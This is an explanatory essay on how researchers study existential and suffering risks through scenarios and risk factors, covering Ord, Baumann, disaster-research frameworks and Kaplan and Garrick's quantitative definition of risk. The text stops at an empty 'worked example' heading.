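# Risk factors and scenarios as methods for studying long-term catastrophic risk

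## What scenarios and risk factors are

Humanity has never suffered a catastrophe that permanently ended its prospects, so researchers have to study such catastrophes without past cases. They use two main methods. One is to write scenarios, which describe a sequence of events leading to an outcome. The other is to study risk factors, which are conditions that make a bad outcome more likely or more severe but are not themselves that outcome. Much research combines the two methods, but they start from different questions.

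One way to study how a war between great powers (roughly, the states with the strongest militaries and worldwide interests) might contribute to a permanent catastrophe is to write a scenario, which is a possible chain of events. The chain can start with a real event. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States sent a U-2 spy plane to the Arctic to gather data on Soviet nuclear tests. According to *Great power conflict*, a research profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the northern lights hid the stars, the pilot made a navigation error, and the plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters went up to protect it, but the pilot realised his mistake and turned back before they met. An analyst could turn this into a scenario by supposing that the Soviet jets arrive sooner. They shoot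 the U-2 down, the American pilots fire back, Moscow takes the skirmish for the start of an attack, both sides launch their missiles, harvests fail, and the survivors never rebuild an industrial society.

The other analyst asks how much a great-power war, whatever started it, would raise the chance of permanent catastrophes of every kind. In a talk, Brian Tse (2018) compared great-power conflict to tobacco. Smoking can kill in many ways, including through lung cancer, and a doctor can advise a patient to quit without knowing which of them would have killed him. 80,000 Hours extends this reasoning to international tension that never becomes war. The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other directly, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. Soviet officials also kept developing biological weapons after signing the 1972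 treaty against them, and leaders were more likely to interpret accidents and false alarms as hostile acts.

### Global catastrophic risk, existential risk and s-risk

"Permanent catastrophe" is a loose term, and the literature has more exact ones. In a 2022 addition to the U.S. Code, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events large enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. A supervolcano eruption is an example. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, estimates that the largest eruptions occur roughly every 15,000 years. Such an eruption could damage ecosystems and destabilise societies worldwide, but humanity might still recover completely.

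An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The impact of an asteroid about three kilometres across is an existential risk because it could kill everyone. Willis and colleagues expect such an impact about once in ten million years. The definition in the U.S. Code covers only extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) also includes three outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its potential. These outcomes are defined in terms of "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might never reach technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects.

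A thought experiment that Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why permanence should matter so much. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from the second to the third was a very much larger loss than the step from the first to the second, whereas most people think the reverse. His reason was that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the third outcome forfeits all of that time.

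The third term is s-risk, short for suffering risk, which means a risk of future suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, treats s-risks as distinct from existential risks, though the two can overlap. For example, if a civilisation spread through space and ran vast numbers of computer simulations detailed enough to contain minds that suffer, an s-risk would have occurred without anyone going extinct.

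### Three uses of a scenario

People write scenarios for different purposes, and the purpose determines what counts as a good one. The most familiar kind is the forecast, in which the author claims that events will go roughly this way, or will do so with a stated probability. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting* (2024), Nathaniel Cooke describes a related formal method, the fault tree. The analyst starts from a failure, such as an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and works backwards through what would have to go wrong at each step to produce it. Where possible, she gives each branch a probability and combines these into a probability for the failure. Events can prove a forecast wrong, and others can check a forecaster's record if she has made enough of them.

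A scenario can also serve as a test case, which planners use to check whether their arrangements would hold up. Often they choose a "reasonable worst case", the most severe version of an event that they still judge plausible enough to prepare for. A health ministry might suppose an influenza pandemic in which a third of hospital staff fall ill in the same month. The exercise is useful if the ministry learns from it that oxygen would run out in the second week, even if nobody there believes the next pandemic will look like this. The U-2 story can also be used to test whether either government would have had the means to explain the stray plane in time if the fighters had met.

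The remaining use of scenarios, which Cooke calls scenario planning, needs several at once. A group writes widely differing descriptions, usually three to five, of how a system might plausibly look at a given date. The system may be the whole world or Singapore's technology sector. Together the descriptions cover a range of futures, and the group looks for a plan that does tolerably well in all of them. The scenarios carry no probabilities. A foreign ministry might write one future in which the great powers cooperate again, one of long armed rivalry and one of open war, without predicting any of them. However, Cooke observes that without concrete predictions it is hard to tell good foresight methods from bad ones, and that few researchers have tried.

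Scenarios in this technical sense came out of military planning after the Second World War. At RAND in the 1950s, Herman Kahn used them to think through how a nuclear war, which no general had experienced, might begin and unfold. The oil company Shell later adapted the method to business. By the early 1970s, shortly before the oil shock of 1973, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell were giving managers sets of contrasting futures, some of which included a sharp rise in the price of oil.

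### What makes something a risk factor

*Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), a post by Tobias Baumann on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, takes the concept of a risk factor from disaster prevention. Baumann's example is poor governance, which does not cause any specific disaster but may hinder an effective response to one and so increase the damage. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor*, which draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), defines a risk factor more narrowly, as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Something that lowers that probability is called a security factor.

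The narrower definition leaves out severity. This matters a great deal for s-risks, because the amount of suffering could vary enormously between bad futures, but hardly matters for extinction, which doesn't come in degrees. Baumann and Ord have both proposed lists of specific risk factors.

A risk factor is easy to confuse with a hazard, which is the harmful event itself. Willis and colleagues assessed six threats and hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They also identified four things that govern how the risks from all six change: the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten the stability of societies, and interactions among the hazards. Immature global governance, for example, can leave the world without a plan when an asteroid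 is approaching, but the asteroid is the hazard.

A risk factor also differs from the cause of a particular event. Had the U-2 incident ended in war, historians would have listed the northern lights among the war's causes, because they hid the stars from the pilot. But the northern lights are not a risk factor for nuclear war. They mattered that night by coincidence, whereas tension between the two governments would have made almost any mishap more dangerous. A risk factor can also be present without causing the outcome. Smoking, for example, is a risk factor even for the many smokers who never develop lung cancer.

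Warning signs are harder to separate from risk factors, since a condition may predict trouble without causing it. 80,000 Hours imagines a "tension metre", a device that measures international tension. A high reading would be a warning sign, but reducing the tension would make people safer in a way that forcing the needle down would not. A causal risk factor, such as the tension itself, is one whose change would change the risk, which excludes factors that merely accompany the risk. The distinction is needed because epidemiologists often use "risk factor" for anything that predicts a disease, whether or not it helps cause it.

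Finally, the outcome is the catastrophe that might happen, such as extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

### Nuclear war as both catastrophe and risk factor

These distinctions are harder to apply to nuclear war. Willis and colleagues judge that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and could even cause human extinction through severe ecological damage. That would be a catastrophe on any definition. But a smaller nuclear war might leave most people alive, with weaker institutions and smaller food stores, and so less able to cope with a pandemic ten years later. It would then be a risk factor for a different kind of catastrophe.

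Whether a large nuclear war counts as a risk factor depends on the outcome being studied. If the outcome is a global catastrophe, the war is itself that outcome. If the outcome is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent of people may or may not lead to it, and the war is a risk factor to the extent that it makes that loss more likely.

Some difficulties remain, because the definition of the outcome is unsettled. One question in Greaves (2023), *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is whether to define the term ex post, by how the future turns out, or ex ante, by how far humanity's prospects fall at the time. Suppose the 99 per cent war leaves survivors with a small chance of rebuilding. On an ex ante definition, the war could already be an existential catastrophe when it happens. On an ex post definition, we could not classify it until later, and it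 would not count as one if the survivors rebuilt.

The double role also affects how to read estimates. The 80,000 Hours profile gives a guess of between 0.05 and 2 per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe "directly due to war" in the next century. This leaves out whatever war and tension add to other dangers. An estimate of the full contribution would have to include that share without counting any of it twice.

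### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Risk assessment* (Hagenlocher, Thieken and colleagues, 2020), a chapter in a European Union report on disasters, gives the standard definitions. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that could do harm. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings, ecosystems and other things of value in places where the hazard could reach them. Vulnerability is how prone they are to harm when it does.

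In Cooke's example, the hazard is an earthquake that strikes a village. The village is exposed because it stands in an earthquake zone, and vulnerable because its houses are badly built and it has no warning system. The same earthquake in an empty desert would kill nobody, and if the village had sound houses it might kill very few. Cooke adds two more elements, the villagers' capacity to cope (skills, tools, experience of earlier disasters) and the response, such as a relief operation, which can make matters better or worse. One disaster can also lead to another. If the earthquake destroys the village's only granary, famine may follow, and then social strife. Writers in this field sometimes write the elements as a product (hazard times exposure times vulnerability and so on), but Cooke warns against putting numbers into the formula because the elements overlap. It is only a reminder that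 they all matter.

A risk factor can increase hazard, exposure or vulnerability. International tension makes war, a hazard, more frequent. The growth of a city along a geological fault exposes more people to earthquakes. Dependence on a single granary makes a village more vulnerable. "Risk factor" is therefore a broader term than "vulnerability", though many of the factors that disaster researchers study are vulnerabilities.

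Cooke considers exposure a useful category even at the scale of the whole world, where everyone can seem exposed by definition. Refuges on remote islands might shield some people from some hazards. Where everyone is exposed to a new technology, analysts can still ask which steps led to that exposure and who could have stopped at one of them.

Cooke also gives an example that combines a scenario with its risk factors. A group of eco-terrorists, driven by climate change, inequality and social divisions worsened by AI-generated misinformation, engineers several pathogens and releases them at airports. Humanity dies out, in large part because dysfunctional governments fail to respond in time. The pathogens caused the deaths, but better government might have prevented the extinction, so it is unclear whether to classify it as extinction by synthetic biology. Cooke reports that, for this reason,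 many researchers now ask how much something could contribute to the overall level of extinction risk, rather than whether it is an extinction risk.

That way of asking has a history in medicine. In 1948 researchers began following more than 5,000 residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, recording things like blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking and tracking who developed heart disease. Their study made "risk factor" a common term. Disaster research independently moved in a similar direction. According to Hagenlocher and colleagues, early work focused on the hazard, such as how often floods, droughts and storms occurred and how strong they were, and the phrase "natural disaster" reflected a belief that such events were random or purely natural. From the 1970s, critics called for attention to vulnerability, including the social, economic and political structures that put some people in danger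 and not others.

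## The risk factors proposed for existential and suffering risks

Researchers' lists of risk factors for existential risks and s-risks rest mostly on arguments about how a condition could lead to a catastrophe, with some support from history and psychology. The Framingham researchers could follow about 5,000 patients for decades and count how many became ill, but there is no similar group of civilisations to observe. Some of the lists name broad conditions, such as hostility between states, while others classify the weaknesses that would let a hazard cause a catastrophe.

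### Baumann's two lists for s-risks

Tobias Baumann published a list of risk factors for s-risks in 2019 and revised it in 2022. Both versions have four factors. The table pairs each 2019 factor with its closest counterpart in the revision, though the last two pairs match only loosely.

| 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Advanced technological capabilities | Advanced technology and space colonisation |
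| Lack of efforts to prevent s-risks | Lack of prevention |
| Polarisation and divergence of values | Conflict and hostility |
| Inadequate security and law enforcement | Malevolent actors |

Technology comes first because it limits how much suffering is possible. In the 2019 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Baumann argues that humanity will probably spread through the universe once space travel is feasible and pays for itself, which would enormously increase the number of beings that can suffer. New technologies might also make suffering easier to cause, or give someone a new reason to cause it. Baumann thinks technology and space settlement increase how much could be gained or lost, but he doesn't conclude that either is bad, since both could do a great deal of good.

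This factor works differently for extinction, because humanity's survival may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, for instance whether good vaccines come before engineered viruses. Baumann thinks the order matters less for s-risks, because they depend mainly on the long period after civilisation reaches technological maturity, if it ever does, when every feasible technology exists anyway.

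The next factor is a lack of effort. Baumann finds it plausible that people could avert most s-risks if they had the will, so he asks why they might not try. They may not see the danger, because societies usually deal with problems as they come up, and some s-risks may be unstoppable by the time the suffering starts. They may see it but be caught in an arms race, where anyone who stops to take precautions falls behind. Or they may not care, perhaps because the victims would be animals or artificial minds.

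Baumann allows for an exception to the last point. More compassion should reduce suffering that is a by-product of something else, but he is unsure it would reduce suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. Presumably this is because a threat to hurt others only works on people who care about them.

Inadequate security is a risk factor because some people want to harm others, and Baumann expects this to remain true for a long time. In the worst case, the rule of law breaks down completely. But policing can also fail without such a breakdown, for example because the police can't reliably detect a plot or intervene. Baumann doesn't know how anyone would police powerful autonomous AI agents if they became common.

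Baumann thinks that strong military defence might be even more dangerous for s-risks than strong offensive weapons, which are usually feared because they tempt a state to strike first. Suppose that several powers each hold a region of space, so far apart that none can invade another. A ruler could then torture the inhabitants of his own region without fear of punishment from outside. If Baumann is right, strong defence could be a security factor against a war of extinction but a risk factor for s-risks.

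The remaining factor on the 2019 list is polarisation. If future factions have values with little in common, the strongest may ignore everyone else's moral concerns, including concern about suffering. Compromise becomes harder, even on measures against suffering that one side could easily grant another. Conflicts are also more likely to escalate. The more values diverge, the more likely it is that someone's include hatred or sadism. Baumann also expects the four factors to make one another worse.

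The main change in 2022 was to make malevolent actors a separate factor. In 2019 they had appeared in two places, as the people whom security has to stop and as the extreme end of diverging values. The new heading shifts the focus from restraining such people to how they gain power. Replacing polarisation with conflict and hostility is also an improvement. Baumann had noted in 2019 that people with very different values can still tolerate each other, so hostility is closer to the cause of the harm. However, security no longer has a heading, even though the argument about strong defence doesn't depend on anyone being unusually malevolent, since an indifferent ruler whom nobody can deter might be bad enough.

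### Ord's factors that cut across hazards

Toby Ord developed his version for existential risk in *The Precipice* and explained it in an interview when the book came out (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). Writers on existential risk usually divide the total by source, such as asteroids or pandemics. Ord points out that one can also cut across these sources by asking how much lower the total would be if some condition were absent. Tse's comparison of great-power conflict to tobacco rests on the same idea.

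Ord's main example is great-power war, which he guesses accounts for about a tenth of existential risk over the coming century. He thinks the vertical view had distorted his own community's sense of who was working on existential risk. Effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can) would see someone working on asteroids as a colleague, but might not see someone trying to ease tension between China and the United States that way, even though asteroids pose a far smaller risk.

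Climate change, another of Ord's examples, shows how the size of a risk factor depends on what it acts on. Ord puts the chance that climate change itself causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand. He thinks it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of existential risk as a risk factor, and he calls these very rough guesses.

Ord doubts that warming adds much extinction risk by weakening health systems before a natural pandemic. He puts the risk of extinction from such a pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century. If there were a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and it made such a pandemic ten times as dangerous, the extra risk would be less than one in 20,000. Ord finds it more plausible that ordinary warming strains governments and international institutions, which then handle the largest risks less well. He puts the risk from AI at about 10 per cent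 this century. If the strain accounted for a tenth of that, it would contribute one percentage point.

The second calculation gives a much larger answer only because it starts from a much larger risk, so anyone who rejects Ord's figure for AI should reject the answer too. Ord says he is only sketching combinations of numbers. He also reports that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is considerably more dangerous than he does, largely because they expect it to act through risk factors and the collapse of civilisation.

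Security factors reduce existential risk. Ord suggests that better education might be one, along with much else that people already value. He worries that this makes the concept too easy to apply. Almost any worthwhile activity could count as reducing existential risk by some route, and people might use that to justify continuing with popular causes instead of giving more attention to neglected, specific dangers.

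### Malevolent leaders

Malevolence has received more detailed treatment than most of the factors on these lists. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) starts from four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism combines an inflated sense of self-importance with a need for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in the suffering of others. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the rest. All four come in degrees, and many people show them mildly. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people in whom at least some of the traits are very pronounced.

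Their historical evidence comes mainly from Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who showed such traits and presided over some of the worst atrocities on record. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader whose rule ended in mass death. In reply, Althaus and Baumann point to people who held power in fairly autocratic systems and governed much better, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. This reply is weaker than it seems, since observers may credit Gorbachev with a kinder personality partly because of how his rule turned out.

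Malevolent people are more likely to seek power, since narcissism and Machiavellianism often include an obsession with it, and the same traits may help them win it. Some research suggests that such people are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Revolutions and other upheavals also seem to make it easier for them to gain power, and Althaus and Baumann list poverty, inequality, ethnic or religious conflict and widespread resentment as further conditions that may help them.

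The most dangerous psychopaths may also be the hardest to spot. Psychologists mostly study those who were caught and imprisoned. A widely used checklist for psychopathy has 20 items in two groups, one for traits such as cruelty and manipulation and the other for impulsiveness and poor planning. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both. Such people can wait, hide their motives and pass for selfless public servants.

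A malevolent leader could make many other risk factors worse. Althaus and Baumann suggest that he would encourage extremism, take reckless chances in a crisis, weaken public institutions and make war between great powers more likely, though they call the evidence for these links "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident in them. Like nuclear war, malevolence can be the main cause of a catastrophe as well as a risk factor for others. With sufficiently advanced technology, including some way to live indefinitely, a dictator might rule the whole world permanently. That would be an existential catastrophe, and also an s-risk if nobody could restrain his sadism.

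The countermeasure Althaus and Baumann discuss most is a test that people cannot cheat. Existing tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie in both. Former colleagues might give a truer picture, though the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans that detect pleasure at the sight of someone in pain would be harder to fool, but developing them would take a lot of scientific progress. Althaus and Baumann compare such tests to security clearances, which already involve intrusive checks that nobody would accept for a routine job.

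If highly malevolent people are rare, even a good test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and a test catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 59 people, and about 50 of them would not be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that errors are unavoidable and that a government could misuse such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

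Political measures need no new science. Promoting democracy and reducing instability should help, although many people already work on them. Electoral reforms that reward cooperation between parties might make ruthlessness less of an advantage. Althaus and Baumann also favour more women in leadership, because the dark traits are markedly more common among men. They concede that political thinkers may have found the best measures, such as the separation of powers and democracy, long ago.

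Their most contentious suggestion is that if genetic enhancement happens, people should use it to select against extreme malevolence, though they do not advocate enhancement itself. Genes account for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality. Parents who were already choosing among embryos could avoid those with genetic scores for dark traits above, say, the 99th percentile, which would barely change the average. But a regime might use the same technique to breed out rebelliousness by calling it "antisocial tendencies", and so bring about the permanent tyranny the policy was meant to prevent.

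The essay has had some influence on career advice. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the problem "sometimes recommended". The organisation thinks work on it could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

### Classifications built on vulnerability

Baumann and Ord name conditions that affect the whole world. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) start by asking, as disaster researchers do, why a hazard does so much harm when it arrives. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that first appeared in 2018, they object to existential risk research's focus on sudden events that could kill everyone. Such an event would be enough to end humanity, but several lesser troubles could also combine to do so over a longer period, and they think this may be the more likely path.

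They therefore apply hazard, vulnerability and exposure to existential risk, and sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they come about. An ontological vulnerability exists because of what human beings are or where they live. A passive one exists because nobody acted, an active one because somebody acted inadequately or wrongly, and an intentional one because somebody created it on purpose. For example, people's need to eat is an ontological vulnerability. A food vulnerability is passive if governments never build reserves, active if a subsidy leads every farmer to plant the same crop, and intentional if an army burns its enemy's granaries.

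This classification is useful because it suggests remedies. The need to eat will not go away, but a government can build reserves or withdraw a subsidy, and treaties can forbid attacks on granaries. Liu and colleagues, who approach the subject from law and policy, think that researchers who look only at hazards will overlook such options. They also worry about simple technical fixes. Expanding vaccine production is worth doing, but politicians may use it as a symbolic gesture and put off harder reforms.

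Some remedies also create new dangers. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might stop a terrorist from engineering a pandemic but could help a totalitarian government identify people to arrest. It could also reveal the location of a rival's nuclear weapons, which would undermine deterrence that depends on keeping them hidden.

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks catastrophes down differently, by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or contain it. A system is critical if disrupting it beyond some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Examples include the human body, the climate and the food supply. If a large asteroid hit Earth, the food supply would fail because dust would block the sunlight. The failure would spread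 because the atmosphere would carry the dust everywhere, and nobody could prevent it because nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a grid, arranged by the critical systems they affect and the ways they spread. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war have very different causes, but all three could block sunlight for long enough to cause mass starvation. A government that prepares for each separately might conclude that none justifies the cost of developing food that grows without sunlight. The case for developing it is stronger if the government considers all three together. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that helps against several hazards isn't automatically a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard still matter.

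The grid leaves out failures of prevention, since including them would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that begins because a country neglected to monitor disease in animals requires a different policy from one that begins with a laboratory leak. Avin and colleagues give the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of such a failure. Japan's nuclear regulators were also supposed to promote nuclear technology, so they had a conflict of interest well before the accident.

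The EA Forum entry on existential risk factors cites a third approach, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in *Defence in depth against human extinction* (2020). They divide the path to extinction into stages and match each with a layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does become global. For pandemics, laboratory safety is an example of prevention, quarantine of response, and a stocked refuge on a remote island of resilience.

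The three approaches address different practical questions about the same weakness. If a world had no food reserves, Liu and colleagues would ask why, which helps to identify who could change that. Avin and colleagues would ask which hazards could do harm because there are no reserves. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would ask at what point reserves would help. None of the three approaches measures how much risk the missing reserves add, so a long list of vulnerabilities is not evidence that the total danger is large.

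### Objections to the focus on hazards

Some critics think these ideas have had too little effect. Cooke, whose introduction to risk frameworks Nuño Sempere edited, complains that effective altruists and forecasters tend to treat catastrophes as acts of God that strike all of humanity alike. He cites a then-unpublished survey by Ximena Barker Huesca of major texts by Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, which he says found that they pay little attention to anything but hazards and give thin accounts of how society shapes risk. He also complains that people uncritically adopt Ord's table of risk probabilities and base major life decisions on it.

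Cooke admits that it is hard to cite an absence, and the complaint is too sweeping, because Ord's book discusses risk factors as well as presenting the table, and Baumann's lists hardly mention hazards. The complaint about the table is partly justified, though. A reader who remembers only that AI has one number and pandemics another will probably think of risk in vertical slices, one for each hazard.

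The imbalance may arise partly because some dangers are easier to study than others. Cooke summarises an argument by Karin Kuhlemann, who distinguishes "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. A sexy risk, such as an asteroid strike, belongs to one academic discipline, happens suddenly and might have a technical solution. Unsexy risks build up slowly, cross several disciplines and come mostly from ordinary human behaviour, so they are harder to explain and work on them is harder to fund. Many risk factors have the same drawbacks.

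Cooke would like researchers to trace vulnerability back to its origins. He describes a model from disaster research, Pressure and Release, that does this in three steps. Root causes, such as an economic system or a colonial past, produce more immediate pressures, which in turn produce unsafe conditions where the hazard strikes. If migrants build shacks on a slope that floods, the shacks are the unsafe condition. The pressure might be the city's rapid growth, and the root cause might be a system of land ownership that left the migrants with nowhere else to go. A researcher could list any of the three as a risk factor, but they may all belong to one causal chain.

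### Risk that comes from connections

More recent proposals focus more on how the parts of the world are connected than on the weakness of any one part. Cooke uses the term global systemic risk for dangers that arise because flows of food, energy, money and information tie societies closely together. These links make the world economy efficient, but they also mean that a ship stuck in the Suez Canal can disrupt trade on other continents. Such a system can even change abruptly through its internal workings alone.

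The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a similar argument about industrial accidents. As Cooke explains it, Perrow thought that major accidents are inevitable in systems where one part can affect many others in ways that operators do not foresee, and where trouble spreads too fast for them to react. Buffers and delays help, but extra safety equipment sometimes doesn't, because it adds parts that can fail in new combinations. If the world economy is such a system, its complexity and speed are risk factors. Critics have called Perrow's theory vague and hard to test, and both problems would be worse at the scale of the world.

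International bodies have taken up some of this thinking. *What could go wrong?*, an overview of possible crises on the blog Existential Crunch, describes a 2023 report by Stauffer and colleagues for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. They looked for hazards with "escalation potential", meaning they could set off a chain of failures ending in a global or existential catastrophe if combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures. This approach still starts with a list of hazards, but selects them partly by the vulnerabilities that could make them escalate.

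Researchers have begun to treat AI as a risk factor as well as a hazard. Liu and colleagues had already suggested that unemployment from automation, frequent cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda might make the public distrust both technology and its regulators. None of these would be a global catastrophe, but they could lead to rushed and harmful laws, or damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with climate change or engineered diseases.

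In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which an advanced AI system causes one abrupt disaster, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. On the accumulative account, there may be no separate hazard for the risk factors to make worse. The catastrophe occurs when the disruptions have weakened society too much for it to recover. This makes risk factors harder to distinguish from the outcome, because a disruption that raises the probability of the catastrophe would later count as part of it.

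## How each method divides up the total risk

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. Scenarios and risk factors are two ways to break that figure down. The scenarios' shares add up to the total, but the contributions of different risk factors usually don't.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Engineers who study nuclear reactors worked out the scenario approach in detail. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst writes one row for each scenario. Each row holds a triplet, made up of a description of the scenario (s), its probability (p) and a measure of the damage (x). The risk is the complete set of rows:

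R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Risk analysts still use this definition, among them Elisabeth Paté-Cornell in a paper for the Hoover Institution.

Each row is a category. In a reactor, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. Kaplan and Garrick want the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event counts twice. This is harder for global catastrophes. If a government releases an engineered virus in the middle of a nuclear war and nobody survives, the analyst has to decide which row the deaths belong in.

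Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it would treat a rare disaster and a frequent minor accident alike. They instead sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. This produces a curve that shows the probability of at least a given level of damage. The total risk of existential catastrophe is a single point on such a curve. An analyst who cares only about that point can drop the damage term x from each triplet and add up the probabilities. An analyst studying s-risks would need the whole curve, because severity matters too.

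An event that can happen only once can still have a probability, if probability means a degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick use the word this way and keep "frequency" for what one would count in repeated trials. To fix the scale, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as she would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Ord's one in six is likewise his degree of confidence, based on what he knows and believes. Another analyst with different evidence may have a different total to divide, so any comparison of the two methods has to use the same analyst and the same evidence for both.

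No list of scenarios can be complete. Critics made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, saying they worried about the scenarios the analysts hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but denied that it was a reason not to build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. Their reply depends on the gaps being about the same size, but an old technology with a long record of accidents probably holds fewer surprises than a new one.

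Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to add one more row, number N + 1, for every scenario not otherwise on the list. This makes the list complete by definition and replaces a vague worry about missing scenarios with the question of what probability to give the extra row. They propose estimating this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the extra row has happened yet. If one had, they would have given it its own row.

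The value of this evidence depends on the length of the record. Ord used similar reasoning about natural dangers when he spoke to Wiblin and colleagues. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk, including from dangers nobody has discovered, is probably below one in 2,000 per century.

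The record is far too short to estimate the risk from human-made dangers. If nuclear weapons had posed a 10 per cent risk per century since 1945, humanity would still have had a better than nine in ten chance of getting this far. The list of nuclear scenarios was also missing a major one for much of that time. Ord points out that people talked about nuclear weapons ending the world from early on, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight, until 1982 and 1983. His estimate of one in a thousand for climate change also comes mainly from the extra row. He knows of no mechanism by which warming would end civilisation for good, but he doesn't trust the models enough to rule one out.

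### The contribution of a risk factor

A factor's contribution is the difference between two totals. If X is the catastrophe and F is the factor, then:

contribution of F = P(X with F at its present level) − P(X with F at its lowest achievable level)

Some factors, such as international tension, come in degrees. Others, such as a war, are events, and their "level" is the probability that they happen. For a security factor, the analyst would instead ask how far the total risk would fall if the factor rose to its highest achievable level.

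Ord has said that the global burden of disease studies, which he knew from earlier work on global health, helped to inspire his version of the idea. Those studies divide the world's ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks. The researchers also wanted to know how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, a question that cuts across those causes because smoking contributes to both cancer and heart attacks. *On the comparable quantification of health risks* (Murray and Lopez, 1999) examines how to compare the size of such different risks. *Comparative quantification of health risks* (Murray, Ezzati and colleagues, 2003) explains that researchers had traditionally studied each risk factor with its own methods, often in only a few places, which made the results hard to compare.

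Researchers had to choose a level of each risk factor to compare against. For smoking it can be zero, but nobody has a blood pressure of zero. They can use the level that would be healthiest in theory, one that a real population could plausibly reach, or one that a government could reach at reasonable cost. Each choice gives a different estimate of the contribution of high blood pressure. The same problem arises with war. Ord imagines pressing a button that guarantees no war between great powers for a century, which corresponds to the healthiest level in theory. Diplomats could achieve only part of that, so they could reduce the risk by less.

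Ord guesses that this button would remove a tenth of the total risk. He expects that the great powers would then cooperate better against other dangers and build fewer weapons. A tenth of one in six is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than he assigns to all natural risks combined, and he thinks the comparison is fair because both figures are in percentage points of the same total.

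He doesn't claim much precision. He asks readers to start from their own estimate of the total risk and consider how much of it would vanish. Someone who puts the total at 1 per cent and agrees about the tenth would attribute only a tenth of a percentage point to war. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical reading notes, lists the estimate among the claims that the chapter supports poorly or not at all, though it calls some of those claims intuitively plausible.

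### A worked example

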